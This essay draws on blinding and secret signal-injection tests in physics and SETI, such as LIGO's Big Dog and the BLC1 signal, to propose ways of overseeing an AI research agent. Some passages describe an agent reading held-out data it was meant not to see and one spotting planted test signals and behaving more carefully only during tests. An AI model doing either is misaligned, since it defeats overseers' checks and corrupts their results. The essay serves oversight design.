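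There is less evidence that blinding improves results. In *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project*, 120 teams answered the same research question after either preregistering an analysis or developing one on altered data. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen, who helped run the study, report that the blinded teams deviated less from their plans. That makes blinding practical, but it doesn't show that the blinded teams' conclusions were more accurate. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) argued that researchers should test empirically whether blinding works. For now, the case for blinding is based mostly on its mechanism, which is hard to dispute, and on a few examples like the split A2.

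### The costs

In 2023 the physicist Robert Golub argued, in a paper subtitled "Is this trip necessary?", that blinding has little place in physics. Benesch (2023) quotes Golub's conclusions in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, a message to colleagues on the MOLLER experiment. Golub notes that even Klein and Roodman found surprisingly little evidence of bias. He also argues that blinding makes it harder to study unanticipated systematic errors and to follow up surprises that appear only when the data are unblinded. In medicine, he says, even double-blind trials have not stopped determined experimenters from biasing their results. Golub would rather rely on physicists' character than on blinding.

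Benesch responded that the team could leave perhaps the first 10% of its data unblinded to study systematic errors. Klein and Roodman had recommended something similar in 2005. They quote a physicist who focused on reducing backgrounds in a search for a very rare decay until another laboratory saw it at about 100 times the expected limit. The signal had been in the physicist's own data since the first day, and exploring an open subsample would have revealed it.

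The drawbacks of blinding also depend on its form. A secret offset hides only one number, and analysts can study most systematic errors without knowing that number. Even so, KTeV had to remove its random sign early to finish assessing its errors. Golub's appeal to character is less convincing, because the bias is unconscious and honest people have it too. The appeal is weaker still for an AI agent, because the overseer has no good way to judge the agent's character.

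### Blinding an AI agent

Physicists designed their blinding methods for colleagues who want to stay blind. An AI agent may not want to, so an overseer would need stricter versions of those methods. The requirements below are inferred from human practice rather than from trials comparing blinded and unblinded agents.

First, the agent must not be able to read the withheld data. KTeV's physicists could have removed the offset from their program but chose not to, whereas all of the agent's working programs in Sargsyan's experiment read the held-out file. For an agent, the offset should be in the data themselves, like Dunnington's angle, with the key on a machine the agent can't reach. Encryption alone is not enough, because an agent that controls the computer doing the decryption might recover the offset. *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025),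 for example, describes a program that encrypts its secret offset but must decrypt it to set the signal generator.

For the eye-disease claim, the overseer could give the agent shuffled disease records, but shuffling would also hide the role of diabetes. The overseer could instead divide the analysis, as an earlier muon experiment at Brookhaven did. One group measured the muons' frequency and another measured the magnetic field, and neither could calculate the answer alone. Similarly, one agent could study who receives the drug while another studies who develops the disease. Each could discover that diabetes matters without seeing whether the drug and the disease are associated.

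The agent also must not get feedback from the real data, even through people. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to add numbers, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that the horse failed when nobody present knew both numbers, because it had been responding to unconscious cues. A researcher who has seen the real result could cue an agent by asking it to recheck one analysis but not another. Automatic feedback is riskier. An agent that submits 20 analyses and learns only which ones reached p < 0.05 has still run 20 tests.

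Next, the overseer should freeze the pipeline and run it once. If the pipeline uses a language model, the freeze must include the model version and prompts. One of the language-model studies in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) also fixed the graphics card and driver, with one permitted change. Under its rules, any recorded deviation made every claim "descriptive only", and the researchers applied this to their own results. Klein and Roodman advise correcting mistakes and disclosing them, but the stricter rule seems better for agents, which can quickly produce a plausible reason for almost any change.

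Finally, the agent may have learned the answer in training. Knowing the accepted value of a constant is not a serious problem, because a secret offset still hides whether the new data agree with it. But if earlier papers analysed the same dataset, the agent may know which choices lead to which result, and shuffling the file won't erase that. Data collected after the model's training are safer. Tests for memorised papers can also be wrong. A commenter on the forum post *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* noticed that the post listed a paper from December 2025 as memorised by a model released that October.

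### Preregistering for the next model

Researchers sometimes use a language model as a measuring instrument. For example, a researcher might ask one to read people's food diaries and judge whether they ate less after some treatment. If the first prompt shows no effect, the researcher can reword it until an effect appears. Ordinary preregistration offers little protection, because the researcher can try different prompts on the model before registering.

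Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose using a model that doesn't exist yet:

1. Develop the analysis on current models.
2. Preregister the prompts, settings and statistical test, with a precise rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model.

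They tested this on two tasks that had no real effect to find, using 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, they checked whether it did so again on the next model released.

| Task (100 items each) | True value | Counted as a false effect | False effects | Did not recur on the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
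| How many peer reviews from 2020 did AI write? | 0% | 3% or more | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| How often did people eat fewer calories on the second of two days? | 50% | 53% or more | 44 | 32 (73%) |

Most of these comparisons were retrospective, but Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They preregistered on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of seven combinations that had produced false effects on the previous model, six failed to do so on Grok. Across all models, at least 60% of false effects still disappeared when a simulated cheat registered the most promising combination, and at least 50% when only one company's models were eligible. The protocol detected real effects planted in the diet data about as often as a second run on the same model did. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

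The 53% threshold is loose, since a fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time. In the published diet results, 24% of all usable combinations crossed it, compared with 27% of those that had crossed it on the previous model. Reusing a combination that had worked before therefore gave a cheat almost no advantage, which is what the protocol is meant to achieve. Tuning carried over more in the peer-review task, where the corresponding figures were 12% and 26%. Only two diet results reached 59%, the level that Thomas and colleagues equate with p = 0.05, so the experiment provides little evidence about strongly significant false effects.

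Waiting for a new model would not be enough if the researcher did not also commit to an analysis. Four of the six models released after the preregistration produced a false effect with at least one combination, so a researcher free to try different combinations could have found one. A researcher could also secretly register many analyses and report only the one that worked, although some registries block near-duplicates or eventually make every registration public. Thomas and colleagues tested only two-choice questions. Changing models also would not remove a mistake that all language models share.

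The protocol can't help with the hospital's drug records, which stay the same whichever model reads them. The closest equivalent is to register the frozen pipeline now and run it on future patients. The agent could not have tuned its analysis to those patients' data, but the diabetes problem would remain.

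## Signal-injection tests

Lynch's program Game, which hid a real histogram among 100 fakes, was an early test of whether physicists could recognise a discovery. If the real histogram also contains only noise, a viewer has a 1 in 101 chance of picking it, so a correct pick gives a p-value of only about 0.01. Showing the same printout to ten more people adds little evidence, because they all see the same fluctuation. To reach 5σ this way, Lynch would have needed about 3.5 million fakes.

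Lynch's fakes were decoys, datasets with no effect in them. Decoys measure how often a search or its reviewers raise a false alarm, and planted signals measure how often they miss something. An overseer needs both, because a reviewer could pass every planted-signal test by accepting everything, or every decoy test by rejecting everything.

Planting signals in software takes little effort. *Model Independent Search For New Physics At The Tevatron* (2008) describes how physicists tested CDF's Bump Hunter program. They simulated a specific new signal and added more and more of it to artificial background data until the program reported a discovery. This measures how strong that signal must be for the program to find it. It does not test the people who decide whether to believe the program. Physicists searching for gravitational waves tested that judgment by planting signals without telling their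 colleagues.

### LIGO's plan

LIGO's observatories at Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana, each use lasers to measure tiny changes in the distances between mirrors up to 4 km apart. A gravitational wave, a ripple in space from an event such as the merger of two black holes, would change those distances. In March 2007, before anyone had detected such a wave directly, *Blind Injection* (Weiss, 2007) presented a plan for secret tests.

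LIGO planned to choose at random how many signals to plant in the rest of the observing run. The average was one, which gave a 37% chance of no signal, 37% of one and 18% of two. A committee of eight would prepare the signals, choose the times and inject them, and LIGO's director would keep the record of what had been planted. Everyone else would treat any candidate as real. The search groups would vet it, then a Detection Committee, then the whole collaboration, before anyone asked the director whether it had been planted.

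The committee planted each signal by pushing on the mirrors, so the test checked the instruments as well as the software. The method carried some risk. According to GWOSC's *S5 Burst Hardware Injections*, a list from the centre that publishes LIGO's data, an error in an August 2007 rehearsal put the Livingston detector out of operation.

LIGO also recorded the commands used to push the mirrors, so anyone with access to the full data could have checked for an injection. The plan relied on an "honor system" to keep people from looking, with encryption to be added eventually.

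### The equinox event

On 22 September 2007, near the autumn equinox, an automated search flagged a brief burst in the LIGO detectors. The search was for bursts of any shape, so it had no template to compare with the signal. A year later, Blackburn (2008) was still asking in *Follow up of the Equinox Event* whether the collaboration could claim a detection. One search program had ranked the burst above its threshold, but a second had ranked it below. A third did not cover such low frequencies.

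The analysts estimated how often noise would produce such an event by shifting one observatory's data in time relative to the other's. A real wave reaches both sites within a fraction of a second, so any match between the shifted records must be an accident. Each shift creates a new sample from real noise. About 500 years' worth of shifted data gave a rate of one comparable false alarm every 43 years. The searches together amounted to 5.1 years of searching, so the chance of at least one such accident was about 11%. The collaborations neither confirmed the event nor ruled it out.

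The event was a planted signal, but the reviewers were reasonable not to accept it. Reviewers who accepted every candidate with an 11% chance of being an accident would soon announce a false discovery. A planted signal can be too weak for anyone to identify with confidence, and counting every such miss as a mistake would encourage reviewers to accept too much.

The committee had also planted a simulated merger of a black hole and a neutron star, the dense remnant of a collapsed star. Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2010), in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo*, report that the signal coincided with ground motion at Livingston from earthquakes near Sumatra. An automatic data-quality rule removed that period from the main search. The analysts had planned to check the removed periods for strong candidates, but someone revealed the planted signals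 first. They then found the signal and concluded that they would probably have pursued it if it had been real. Because they already knew it was there, the test could not show whether they were right.

### The Big Dog

On 16 September 2010, the detectors recorded what looked like two massive objects spiralling together. The scientists on duty noticed the signal within about a minute. They called it the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major. According to LIGO's description of the test, they sent alerts to several telescopes, which photographed part of the area and detected no matching flash.

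The statistical work took longer. Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, describe how the estimate developed:

1. With 100 time shifts, no accidental match was as strong as the candidate. This showed only that such accidents happened less than once in 23 years.
2. The analysts then tried every possible shift in steps of five seconds on four months of data, producing the equivalent of 200,000 years of noise.
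3. They found five matches at least as strong, or one every 40,000 years.
4. The search had looked in six categories, so they multiplied the rate by six, giving about one false alarm every 7,000 years.

The probability of such an accident during the 0.47 years of usable data was therefore about 7 in 100,000, or roughly 3.8σ. All five matches paired the candidate's own signal at Hanford with an unrelated burst of noise at Livingston. When the analysts left out the eight seconds around the candidate, no match was as strong. A real effect can thus look less significant when the null data include its own signal. The analysts reported the more cautious figure.

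They also checked seismometers, microphones, magnetometers and other sensors for a disturbance that could have affected both sites. Livingston had recorded a loud glitch nine seconds before the signal ended, but the signal was in the detector's sensitive range for less than four seconds, so the two did not overlap. A secret injection was the only plausible alternative explanation anyone could find.

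The Detection Committee reviewed the work, and the collaborations voted unanimously that it was good enough to announce. By then they had written a discovery paper, two companion papers and material for the public. On 14 March 2011, with 300 people in the room and another 100 connected by video, the director opened the envelope and revealed that the signal was fake. Hundreds of scientists had worked on the exercise at various times over six months.

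The search found the planted signal, but two of the analysts' conclusions did not match what had been intended. The signal was meant to represent a neutron star and a black hole, but the analysts had identified two black holes, and they had placed the source in the wrong part of the sky. Within hours, the team traced both discrepancies to the injection software, which had used an outdated model of the signal and the wrong sign at one detector. Once the team accounted for those errors, the analysis recovered the right values. Overseers who plant signals therefore also have to check that they planted them correctly, or they may blame reviewers for errors in the test.

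Secret injections also change how people work. Slides from LIGO (2017) describe scientists torn between staying up all night for a Nobel Prize and getting some sleep because the event was probably fake. According to the slides, the test gave everyone a reason to doubt their first opinion, whether they thought the event was real or fake. But the scientists who expected a fake had good reason to. Riles (2013), in *Gravitational Waves*, cites estimates that the original LIGO detectors would find at most about 0.8 mergers a year, and perhaps only one in 2,000 years. If the 2010 run averaged one planted signal, any convincing candidate was more likely to be planted than real. Reviewers who work that out may save their effort for later, so planted claims should be rarer than real ones where possible.

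### A forgotten injection

In 2026 a planted signal fooled researchers it was not intended for. *GW070605* (Fong, Cannon and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed LIGO's data from 2005 to 2010 with modern software that, unlike the older programs, could search periods when only one detector was running. The software found an apparent merger of two neutron stars in data from June 2007, with an estimated false-alarm rate of once in about 1.2 billion years.

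Fong and colleagues had already removed all the documented injections and checked LIGO's internal records, which listed no others within four hours of the event. But a plot of the data showed a sharp burst of noise almost exactly at the moment of the merger. The timing seemed suspicious, and they wondered whether someone had planted a signal and cut it off too early. The non-public record of commands sent to one of the Livingston mirrors contained the same waveform. They concluded that the event was a secret, undocumented injection that had been badly made.

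The false-alarm rate correctly ruled out ordinary noise, but it could not show whether the signal came from space or had been planted by a colleague. The episode also shows why overseers should keep a permanent record of every planted signal and, when they can, use a copy of the data. A forgotten planted signal in hospital records could affect how doctors treat patients.

Fong and colleagues also used the Big Dog to compare the old and new software. At a loose threshold, where signals only just stand out from noise, both could detect mergers to about the same distance. At a threshold of one false alarm in 7,000 years, they estimated that the new software would detect about 55 times as many mergers. The estimate is rough because it relies on a single planted signal for the old software's performance. But it illustrates why an overseer should measure how many signals a system misses at the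 threshold for accepting claims, since systems that perform equally at a looser threshold may differ greatly at a stricter one.

### The LHC Olympics

The LHC Olympics 2020 tested machine-learning methods on three "black boxes", each containing a million simulated particle collisions. The organisers did not tell the teams which boxes contained a new particle. The first box contained one, the second contained none, and the third contained one that decayed in two different ways. Stein, Seljak and Dai found the particle in the first box before the organisers revealed the answer, although it appeared in only about 0.08% of the collisions.

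That result was impressive, but three boxes are too few to establish how reliable a method is. A team that tossed a coin to decide whether each box contained a particle would get all three right one time in eight. Asking for the particle's mass makes a lucky success much less likely in a box with a signal, but not in an empty box, where a coin toss is still right half the time. The organisers had also released practice data containing a particle that decayed the same way as the one in the first box, so that box mainly tested whether methods could find a familiar pattern at unfamiliar masses.

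### How many tests are enough

Suppose an overseer plants 30 signals and the reviewers catch them all. If the reviewers' true miss rate is m, the chance of this is (1 − m)^30. That chance falls to 5% when m is about 9.5%, so the overseer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher than 9.5%. The same formula applies to false alarms if the reviewers reject all 30 of 30 decoys. For large numbers of tests, the upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests.

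| Tests passed without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 10.4 million | 0.0000287%, the 5σ level |

A single success like the Big Dog injection is very weak evidence of how often LIGO's reviewers would miss a signal. It mainly showed that the whole process could work, and it exposed problems nobody had been looking for. If reviewers miss one of 30 injected signals, the upper bound on their miss rate is about 15%.

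People cannot review the ten million decoys that software can process if each run is quick, so the practical solution is to test the reviewers and the software separately. The overseer runs the agent on null data, collects its most convincing false positives and gives those to the reviewers as decoys. Ordinary null results would be too easy to reject, because the agent would never have reported them. The planted signals should likewise be ones that the agent has found and written up.

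For the hospital, suppose the reviewers make no mistakes on 30 decoys and 30 planted signals of this kind. The 95% upper confidence bound on each error rate is then 9.5%. At those bounds, the reviewers accept at least 90.5% of real findings and at most 9.5% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of at least 9.5. (The two bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence, not 95%.) The agent's positive result began with odds of 0.08 to 1. If the reviewers accept it, the odds rise to at least 0.76 to 1, or a probability of about 43%. The reviewers may be much better than that, but 60 tests are too few to show it. Confirming the claim at a second hospital would raise its probability to 98%.

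### What injections can miss

These calculations rely on the test cases resembling the real ones. People usually plant the signals they expect to find, and a search built by people with the same expectations will probably find them. SETI researchers face this problem when they train programs on simulated signals, and so do experimenters who plant flaws in papers to test reviewers.

*Gravitational-Wave Detection using Multivariate Analysis* (Adams, Meacher and colleagues, 2013) gives some idea of how much it helps to know the signal's shape. LIGO could make a tentative claim for the Big Dog because it had a detailed model of a merger. In blind tests, searches for bursts of unknown shape had not pushed false-alarm rates much below 0.1 to 1 a year. But when Adams and colleagues trained a program on one type of burst and tested it on others, it still found them and, even in the worst case, was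 as sensitive as the standard method. This is only partly reassuring, because the researchers had thought to simulate all of those shapes. An overseer can broaden the test by asking several people with different theories to design signals, and by varying the signals' strength as well as their shape.

An agent may also recognise a planted signal by its traces. For example, an overseer might create a false protective effect by deleting some patients' diagnoses of eye disease but leave their prescriptions for eye drops. An agent could notice the mismatch and behave more carefully on those records than elsewhere. LIGO's honour system would be a poor defence against an agent like Sargsyan's, which read a held-out file whenever it could. The overseer should keep the injection log on another machine and plant signals through the same process that produces ordinary records. The overseer should then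 ask a separate agent to find the edits, and treat the test as no longer secret if it succeeds.

Secret timing stops an agent or its reviewers from taking special care only during tests. Empty rounds stop them from assuming that there is always a signal to find. If every round contained exactly one signal, a reviewer could accept the best candidate each time without deciding whether it was good enough. LIGO avoided this by choosing the number of injected signals at random, with a 37% chance of none.

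Artefacts are harder to test for. The overseer can plant one, for example by building the diabetes problem into the records of another drug, and see whether the reviewers object, but this only works for artefacts that someone has already thought of. Decoys made from real data are better than simulated ones at covering the rest. LIGO's time-shifted data included every glitch that the detectors had recorded, whether or not anyone understood it, so they showed how often unrelated glitches would line up by chance. They could not show how often one disturbance would affect both sites together, because the shift moved the two recordings of it to different times. The hospital's shuffled records have the same weakness, since shuffling hides the role of diabetes.

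## False alarms in physics and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence

People can plant only the artefacts they have already thought of, but real false alarms show them what they missed. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) has produced many. Its astronomers search enormous amounts of radio data for something nobody has ever seen, and nearly everything they flag turns out to come from human technology.

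### A signal from Proxima Centauri

Over six days in April and May 2019, the Parkes radio telescope in Australia observed Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, for 26 hours to study its flares. Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded SETI programme, searched the same data for signals only a few hertz wide, which transmitters produce but no known natural source does. Its software, turboSETI, also measures how a signal's frequency drifts, because a transmitter on another planet would accelerate relative to the telescope.

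The main defence against interference is to point the telescope at the star, then away from it, then back. A signal from the star should vanish when the telescope points away, but interference from a nearby transmitter usually remains because it leaks in from the side wherever the telescope points.

According to *A radio technosignature search towards Proxima Centauri resulting in a signal-of-interest* (2021), the software recorded 4,172,702 hits, of which 5,160 appeared when the telescope was pointed at the star but not when it was pointed away. The team rejected all but one of these as interference. The remaining one became known as BLC1, for Breakthrough Listen Candidate 1.

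*Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1* (Sheikh, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes why the signal was hard to attribute to a human source. It lay near 982 MHz, in a band reserved for aircraft, and Australia had no registered transmitter at that frequency. It lasted five hours, and its frequency drift changed smoothly, as it would if the transmitter were on a rotating or orbiting body. The team calculated the drift that cars on the nearby highway, aeroplanes, satellites and deep-space probes would produce, and none matched.

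The on/off test was weaker than usual, however. To spend as much time as possible on the star, the flare astronomers had alternated 30 minutes on it with only 5 minutes on a reference source. A shorter observation collects less signal, and the references were mostly quasars, which add radio noise of their own. Together these differences would make a constant signal look about three times weaker off source:

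√(30/5) × (48/38) ≈ 3

BLC1 averaged about 18 times the noise level, so a constant signal of that strength would have registered at about 6 times the noise when the telescope pointed away from its target. Another signal in the same week's data, at about 7 times the noise, was too faint for turboSETI to flag. The software could therefore have passed BLC1 even if the signal had never gone away. Sheikh and colleagues rechecked the nine off-source observations, correcting each for the expected drift, which should have revealed a signal at 6 times the noise. Eight showed nothing, and the ninth contained a faint signal with no drift, which they judged inconclusive.

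The researchers also observed the star again. They found nothing near the frequency in three sessions in November 2020, or in five days of observation in April and May 2021 that used the same equipment, time of day and pointing pattern as the original. This ruled out a beacon that was always on, but it could not show whether the signal came from another planet or from near the telescope, because a transmitter in either place could have been switched off.

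Sheikh and colleagues found the explanation by searching the hits for others that appeared at the same time as BLC1 and drifted in proportion to it. There were 111, all of which the turboSETI software had rejected because they also appeared off source. When the team plotted them, 36 were strikingly similar in shape to BLC1. A further search found 27 mirror images, which drifted in the same way but in the opposite direction. All 63 were certainly interference.

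Many of the lookalikes were separated by multiples of frequencies used in clock oscillators, the parts that keep time in digital electronics. When two signals mix in a circuit, they can create new signals at sums and differences of their frequencies, an effect called intermodulation. If one of the original signals drifts, perhaps because a component is warming up, the new ones drift too. BLC1 and three of the lookalikes were spaced at multiples of 2.000004 MHz, to within measurement error.

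BLC1 was therefore one of perhaps hundreds of such copies. Their strengths varied over time, and BLC1's happened to rise and fall in step with the telescope's movements. The on/off test had removed the copies that would have shown BLC1 was interference. Sheikh and colleagues published this explanation about two and a half years after the observation and a year after they began looking at the star again. They did not identify the device responsible.

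### The verification checklist

Earlier SETI programmes had relied mainly on observing a target again. Sheikh and colleagues turned their investigation into a longer procedure for narrowband signals:

1. Confirm that the instruments were working correctly.
2. Look for the signal in the off-source observations at a lower threshold.
3. Check the observatory's records for known interference at that frequency.
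4. Compare the drift with what moving transmitters and unstable electronics would produce.
5. Compare it with the motions of the target's planets and of the Earth.
6. Search the observatory's archive for earlier appearances.
7. Search the same observation for similar signals at other frequencies.
8. Assess whether any similar signals have the same origin.
9. If they do, find out whether they are interference.
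10. Observe the target again, with the same instrument and with others.

Steps 7 to 9 settled the case, and they were possible only because Breakthrough Listen had kept the rejected hits and the data across the telescope's whole frequency range. Sheikh and colleagues warn that a project that saves storage by keeping only a small window around each interesting signal could lose the evidence that the signal is interference.

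The same check would work on the hospital's eye-disease claim. If the agent saves its discarded results, an overseer could ask for every one that resembles the result it reported. If patients on the blood-pressure drug also seem to have fewer foot ulcers and less nerve damage, both common complications of diabetes, the overseer should suspect that doctors are not giving the drug to diabetics.

Unlike the other steps, step 10 would reject a genuine signal that lasted only one afternoon, so a failure to repeat is weak evidence against an effect unless the effect should persist. Observing from two places at once avoids this problem. Sheikh and colleagues point out that the MeerKAT telescope in South Africa and Parkes can both observe Proxima Centauri for about four and a half hours a day at the same time.

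### A neural network searches 820 stars

BLC1 came from conventional software followed by human inspection. Ma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *A deep-learning search for technosignatures of 820 nearby stars*, used machine learning for more of the judgment. They searched more than 480 hours of data from the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia, which had observed each star three times, alternating with off-source observations of equal length.

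Nobody has a real alien signal to train on, so the team planted simulated ones in real backgrounds. The main training set had 120,000 examples, split equally among plain background, background with added interference, background with a simulated alien signal, and background with both. A neural network learned to compress each example into a few numbers, and a second program, a collection of decision trees that vote, learned to classify the results.

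On 24,000 new simulated examples, the system found 98.5% of the planted signals, and 99.3% of the examples it flagged really contained one. The real search went like this:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Snippets of data searched | about 115 million |
| Flagged by the system | 2,917,789 |
| Left after dropping the most crowded frequencies and requiring 90% confidence | 20,515 |
| Judged promising by people looking at the plots | 8 |

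In the test, 99.3% of the flags were correct, but a person found at most about 0.04% of the search's 20,515 flags promising. Much of this drop comes from different prior odds. Half the test examples contained a planted signal, whereas almost none of the real snippets could have contained an alien one. An overseer who knew only the test score would have expected nearly every detection to be real.

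Ma and colleagues also suggest why the system made more false positives on real data than in testing. The interference was so varied and bright that the model may sometimes have responded to the background instead of the signal. This problem was probably made worse because the backgrounds used for planting signals came from only three of the 1,004 sets of observations. Planting the signals may also have left subtle traces that the model learned to recognise. The system also missed some signals, recovering about 70% of those drifting at 8 hertz per second but only about 35% of those drifting at 10, partly because the training set contained few fast-drifting examples.

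The eight signals appeared in observations of five stars, and earlier turboSETI searches of the same data had found nothing similar. The Green Bank telescope observed all five stars again on 21 May 2022. The system flagged 72 events, but none resembled the original signals. The telescope had recorded the originals in 2016, so the new observations show only that they were not still present more than five years later. Ma and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about where the signals came from.

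Two of the eight signals appeared in observations of the same star about 12 minutes apart, with the same drift rate and frequencies about 4 MHz apart. Ma and colleagues note the shared drift rate, which suggests a common source. Step 7 of the BLC1 checklist would be to search for more related signals and see whether any appeared when the telescope was pointed away from the star.

### SETI practice in 2026

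Breakthrough Listen now applies the BLC1 framework before claiming any candidate, according to *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026). One lesson they draw is that such a framework must exist before an interesting signal arrives. Researchers then have less room to choose checks based on how a favourite candidate would fare.

Newer instruments can also catch interference like BLC1, which seemed to come from a star because it varied in step with the telescope's movements. MeerKAT can form 64 narrow beams at once, so astronomers can compare a star with its neighbours at the same moment instead of minutes later. Another search used radio stations in Ireland and Sweden simultaneously and required a signal to appear at both. This rules out interference from a faulty device near either station, though a signal from a satellite visible from both countries could still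 pass.

Teams routinely plant simulated signals to test their software, and they also use real transmitters. Breakthrough Listen has detected the faint carrier signals of the Voyager spacecraft, and MeerKAT picked up transmissions from the James Webb Space Telescope. In 2023 a European spacecraft orbiting Mars sent a simulated alien message to Earth, which let several observatories practise the whole process. Real transmissions are better tests than planted signals in one respect, because they arrive from space and pass through every part of the telescope, but they still test only for signals that resemble human ones.

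Researchers now use machine learning in the search itself, partly to reduce how much people must inspect. *Anomaly Detection and Radio-frequency Interference Classification with Unsupervised Learning* (Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that groups similar hits and discards the large groups, on the theory that common shapes are interference and an alien signal would be an outlier. The program produced 99.3% fewer false events than an earlier search of 97 galaxies.

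Jacobson-Bell and colleagues also planted 100 artificial events to measure how many real ones the program would lose, because a filter that discarded everything would score 100%. The standard software had already lost two of them before the new filter ran. The researchers concede that the program ignores direction when it compares drifts, so it could discard a real signal surrounded by similar interference that drifts the opposite way. Filtering also conflicts with the lesson of BLC1, because it discards the groups where an investigator would look for signals related to a candidate. The discarded hits should therefore stay on file.

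### Mistaking dead code for life

A classifier can also fail on inputs unlike anything in its training data. *Can AI Detect Life?* (Gupta and Adami, 2026) tested this with digital organisms instead of radio signals. Scientists have proposed using AI to recognise traces of life in samples from other worlds, but nobody has a sample of alien life to test it on. Gupta and Adami therefore used Avida, a simulated world in which short computer programs can copy themselves.

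They wrote each program as a string of nine instructions, each represented by one of 26 letters. That allows about 5.4 trillion programs. An earlier project had tested them all and found exactly 36,171 that could sustain a growing population, so the experimenters knew all the right answers, unlike on Mars.

They trained a neural network on most of the self-copying programs and an equal number of others. On 7,236 programs it had not seen, it was 99.97% accurate, with two false positives and no misses. They then tried to fool it:

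1. Start with a string of nine letters, such as all a's.
2. Change one letter at random.
3. Keep the change if the network becomes more confident that the program can copy itself.
4. Repeat until the network has judged 300 strings.

All 1,560 runs reached a confidence of essentially 100%, typically within 150 judgments, but none ended on a program that could copy itself. Most ended three or four letters away from one that could. The network had learned roughly what self-copying programs look like, but not the exact combinations that make them work.

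Guided search was the main reason the classifier was fooled. When Gupta and Adami accepted every random change instead of only the helpful ones, the highest confidence reached in a run averaged between 19% and 29%. Other types of classifier were also easy to fool, although a random forest was harder to fool and sometimes led the search to a real self-copier.

The test score was misleading even without a guided search. Two false positives among 3,618 programs that cannot copy themselves is a rate of about 1 in 1,800. Applied to all 5.4 trillion programs, that would produce about 3 billion false positives, or some 80,000 for each real self-copier. (Two errors are too few for a precise estimate, but the real figure is almost certainly in the thousands or more.)

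It is less clear whether a space mission would encounter such a sample. In the university's article *It's disturbingly easy to trick AI into seeing aliens* (Smith, 2026), Adami argues that there are so many misleading sequences that the chance of encountering one is substantial. But nothing on Mars alters a rock step by step until it fools a classifier, and a mission tests only a few samples. Gupta and Adami are more cautious in their paper, where they acknowledge that their experiment only suggests a vulnerability. Proposed life detectors analyse chemical measurements, not strings of letters.

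The result applies more directly to an AI agent that keeps adjusting a candidate to raise its score, because that agent is running the guided search. A higher score may only mean that the agent has found a better way to fool the classifier. Adami recommends having an independent way to check the AI's work, which is easy in Avida because anyone can run the program and see whether it copies itself.

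### The 750 GeV excess

One false alarm in particle physics was not caused by any fault. *LHC 750 GeV Diphoton excess in a radiative seesaw model* (2015) reports that in mid-December 2015, ATLAS and CMS both announced an excess of photon pairs with a combined mass near 750 GeV. Accepted theory predicted no particle at that mass.

*Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (2016) reported a local significance of 3.9σ for the ATLAS excess. The global significance, which allows for every mass and width searched, was 2.1σ, or about 1 in 56. ATLAS checked the photons behind the excess and found nothing wrong with them. CMS, which had fixed its selection rules before looking at the relevant masses, reported 3.4σ locally and 1.6σ globally in *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions* (2016), and concluded that it needed more data.

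Some theorists were bolder. *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015) put the two experiments' combined global significance above 3σ and called it "strong evidence for new physics". The argument was reasonable, because if ATLAS's excess singles out a mass, CMS can test that mass alone, with little correction for having searched many masses. Combining ATLAS's 2.1σ with the local 2.6σ that the theorists quoted for CMS's new data gives about 3.1σ, or roughly 1 chance in 1,200.

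However, that figure covers only the search for photon pairs, and the two experiments were running many other searches. If they had run 300 equally broad searches, the chance of at least one coincidence this strong would have been about 23%. *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016) warns that such a truly global significance is hard or impossible to estimate thoroughly. It also describes another ATLAS excess, near 2 TeV, that reached 2.5σ globally but did not appear in other decays where a real particle should have appeared.

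By August 2016, each experiment had nearly four times as much new data as it had collected in 2015. If the particle had been real and as strong as the first ATLAS data suggested, the new data alone should have shown it at about 7.6σ, or at nearly 4σ if it were half that strong. *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector* (Lenzi, 2016) reported no significant excess near 750 GeV in the new data, and a global significance below 1σ in the old and new data combined. *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV* (CMS, 2016) reported no significant excess there either. The episode lasted less than eight months.

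### OPERA's early neutrinos

The OPERA experiment measured how long neutrinos took to travel 730 km through the Earth from CERN, near Geneva, to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. In September 2011, the team reported that the neutrinos arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The significance was 6.0σ, which means that chance alone would produce a discrepancy at least that large about one time in a billion.

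As a precaution, the team had analysed the data blind, deliberately using out-of-date timing corrections until it had settled on a method. Some critics doubted the statistical analysis, because CERN had sent the neutrinos in long pulses and nobody could tell when within a pulse a particular neutrino had left. CERN then sent much shorter pulses, and twenty neutrinos from these also arrived about 60 nanoseconds early.

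In February 2012, five months after the announcement, the team disclosed two faults in its timing equipment. The more serious was a badly connected fibre-optic cable, which delayed the time signal from a GPS receiver by about 73 nanoseconds and made the neutrinos seem to arrive early. The other fault, a clock running slightly fast, partly cancelled this error.

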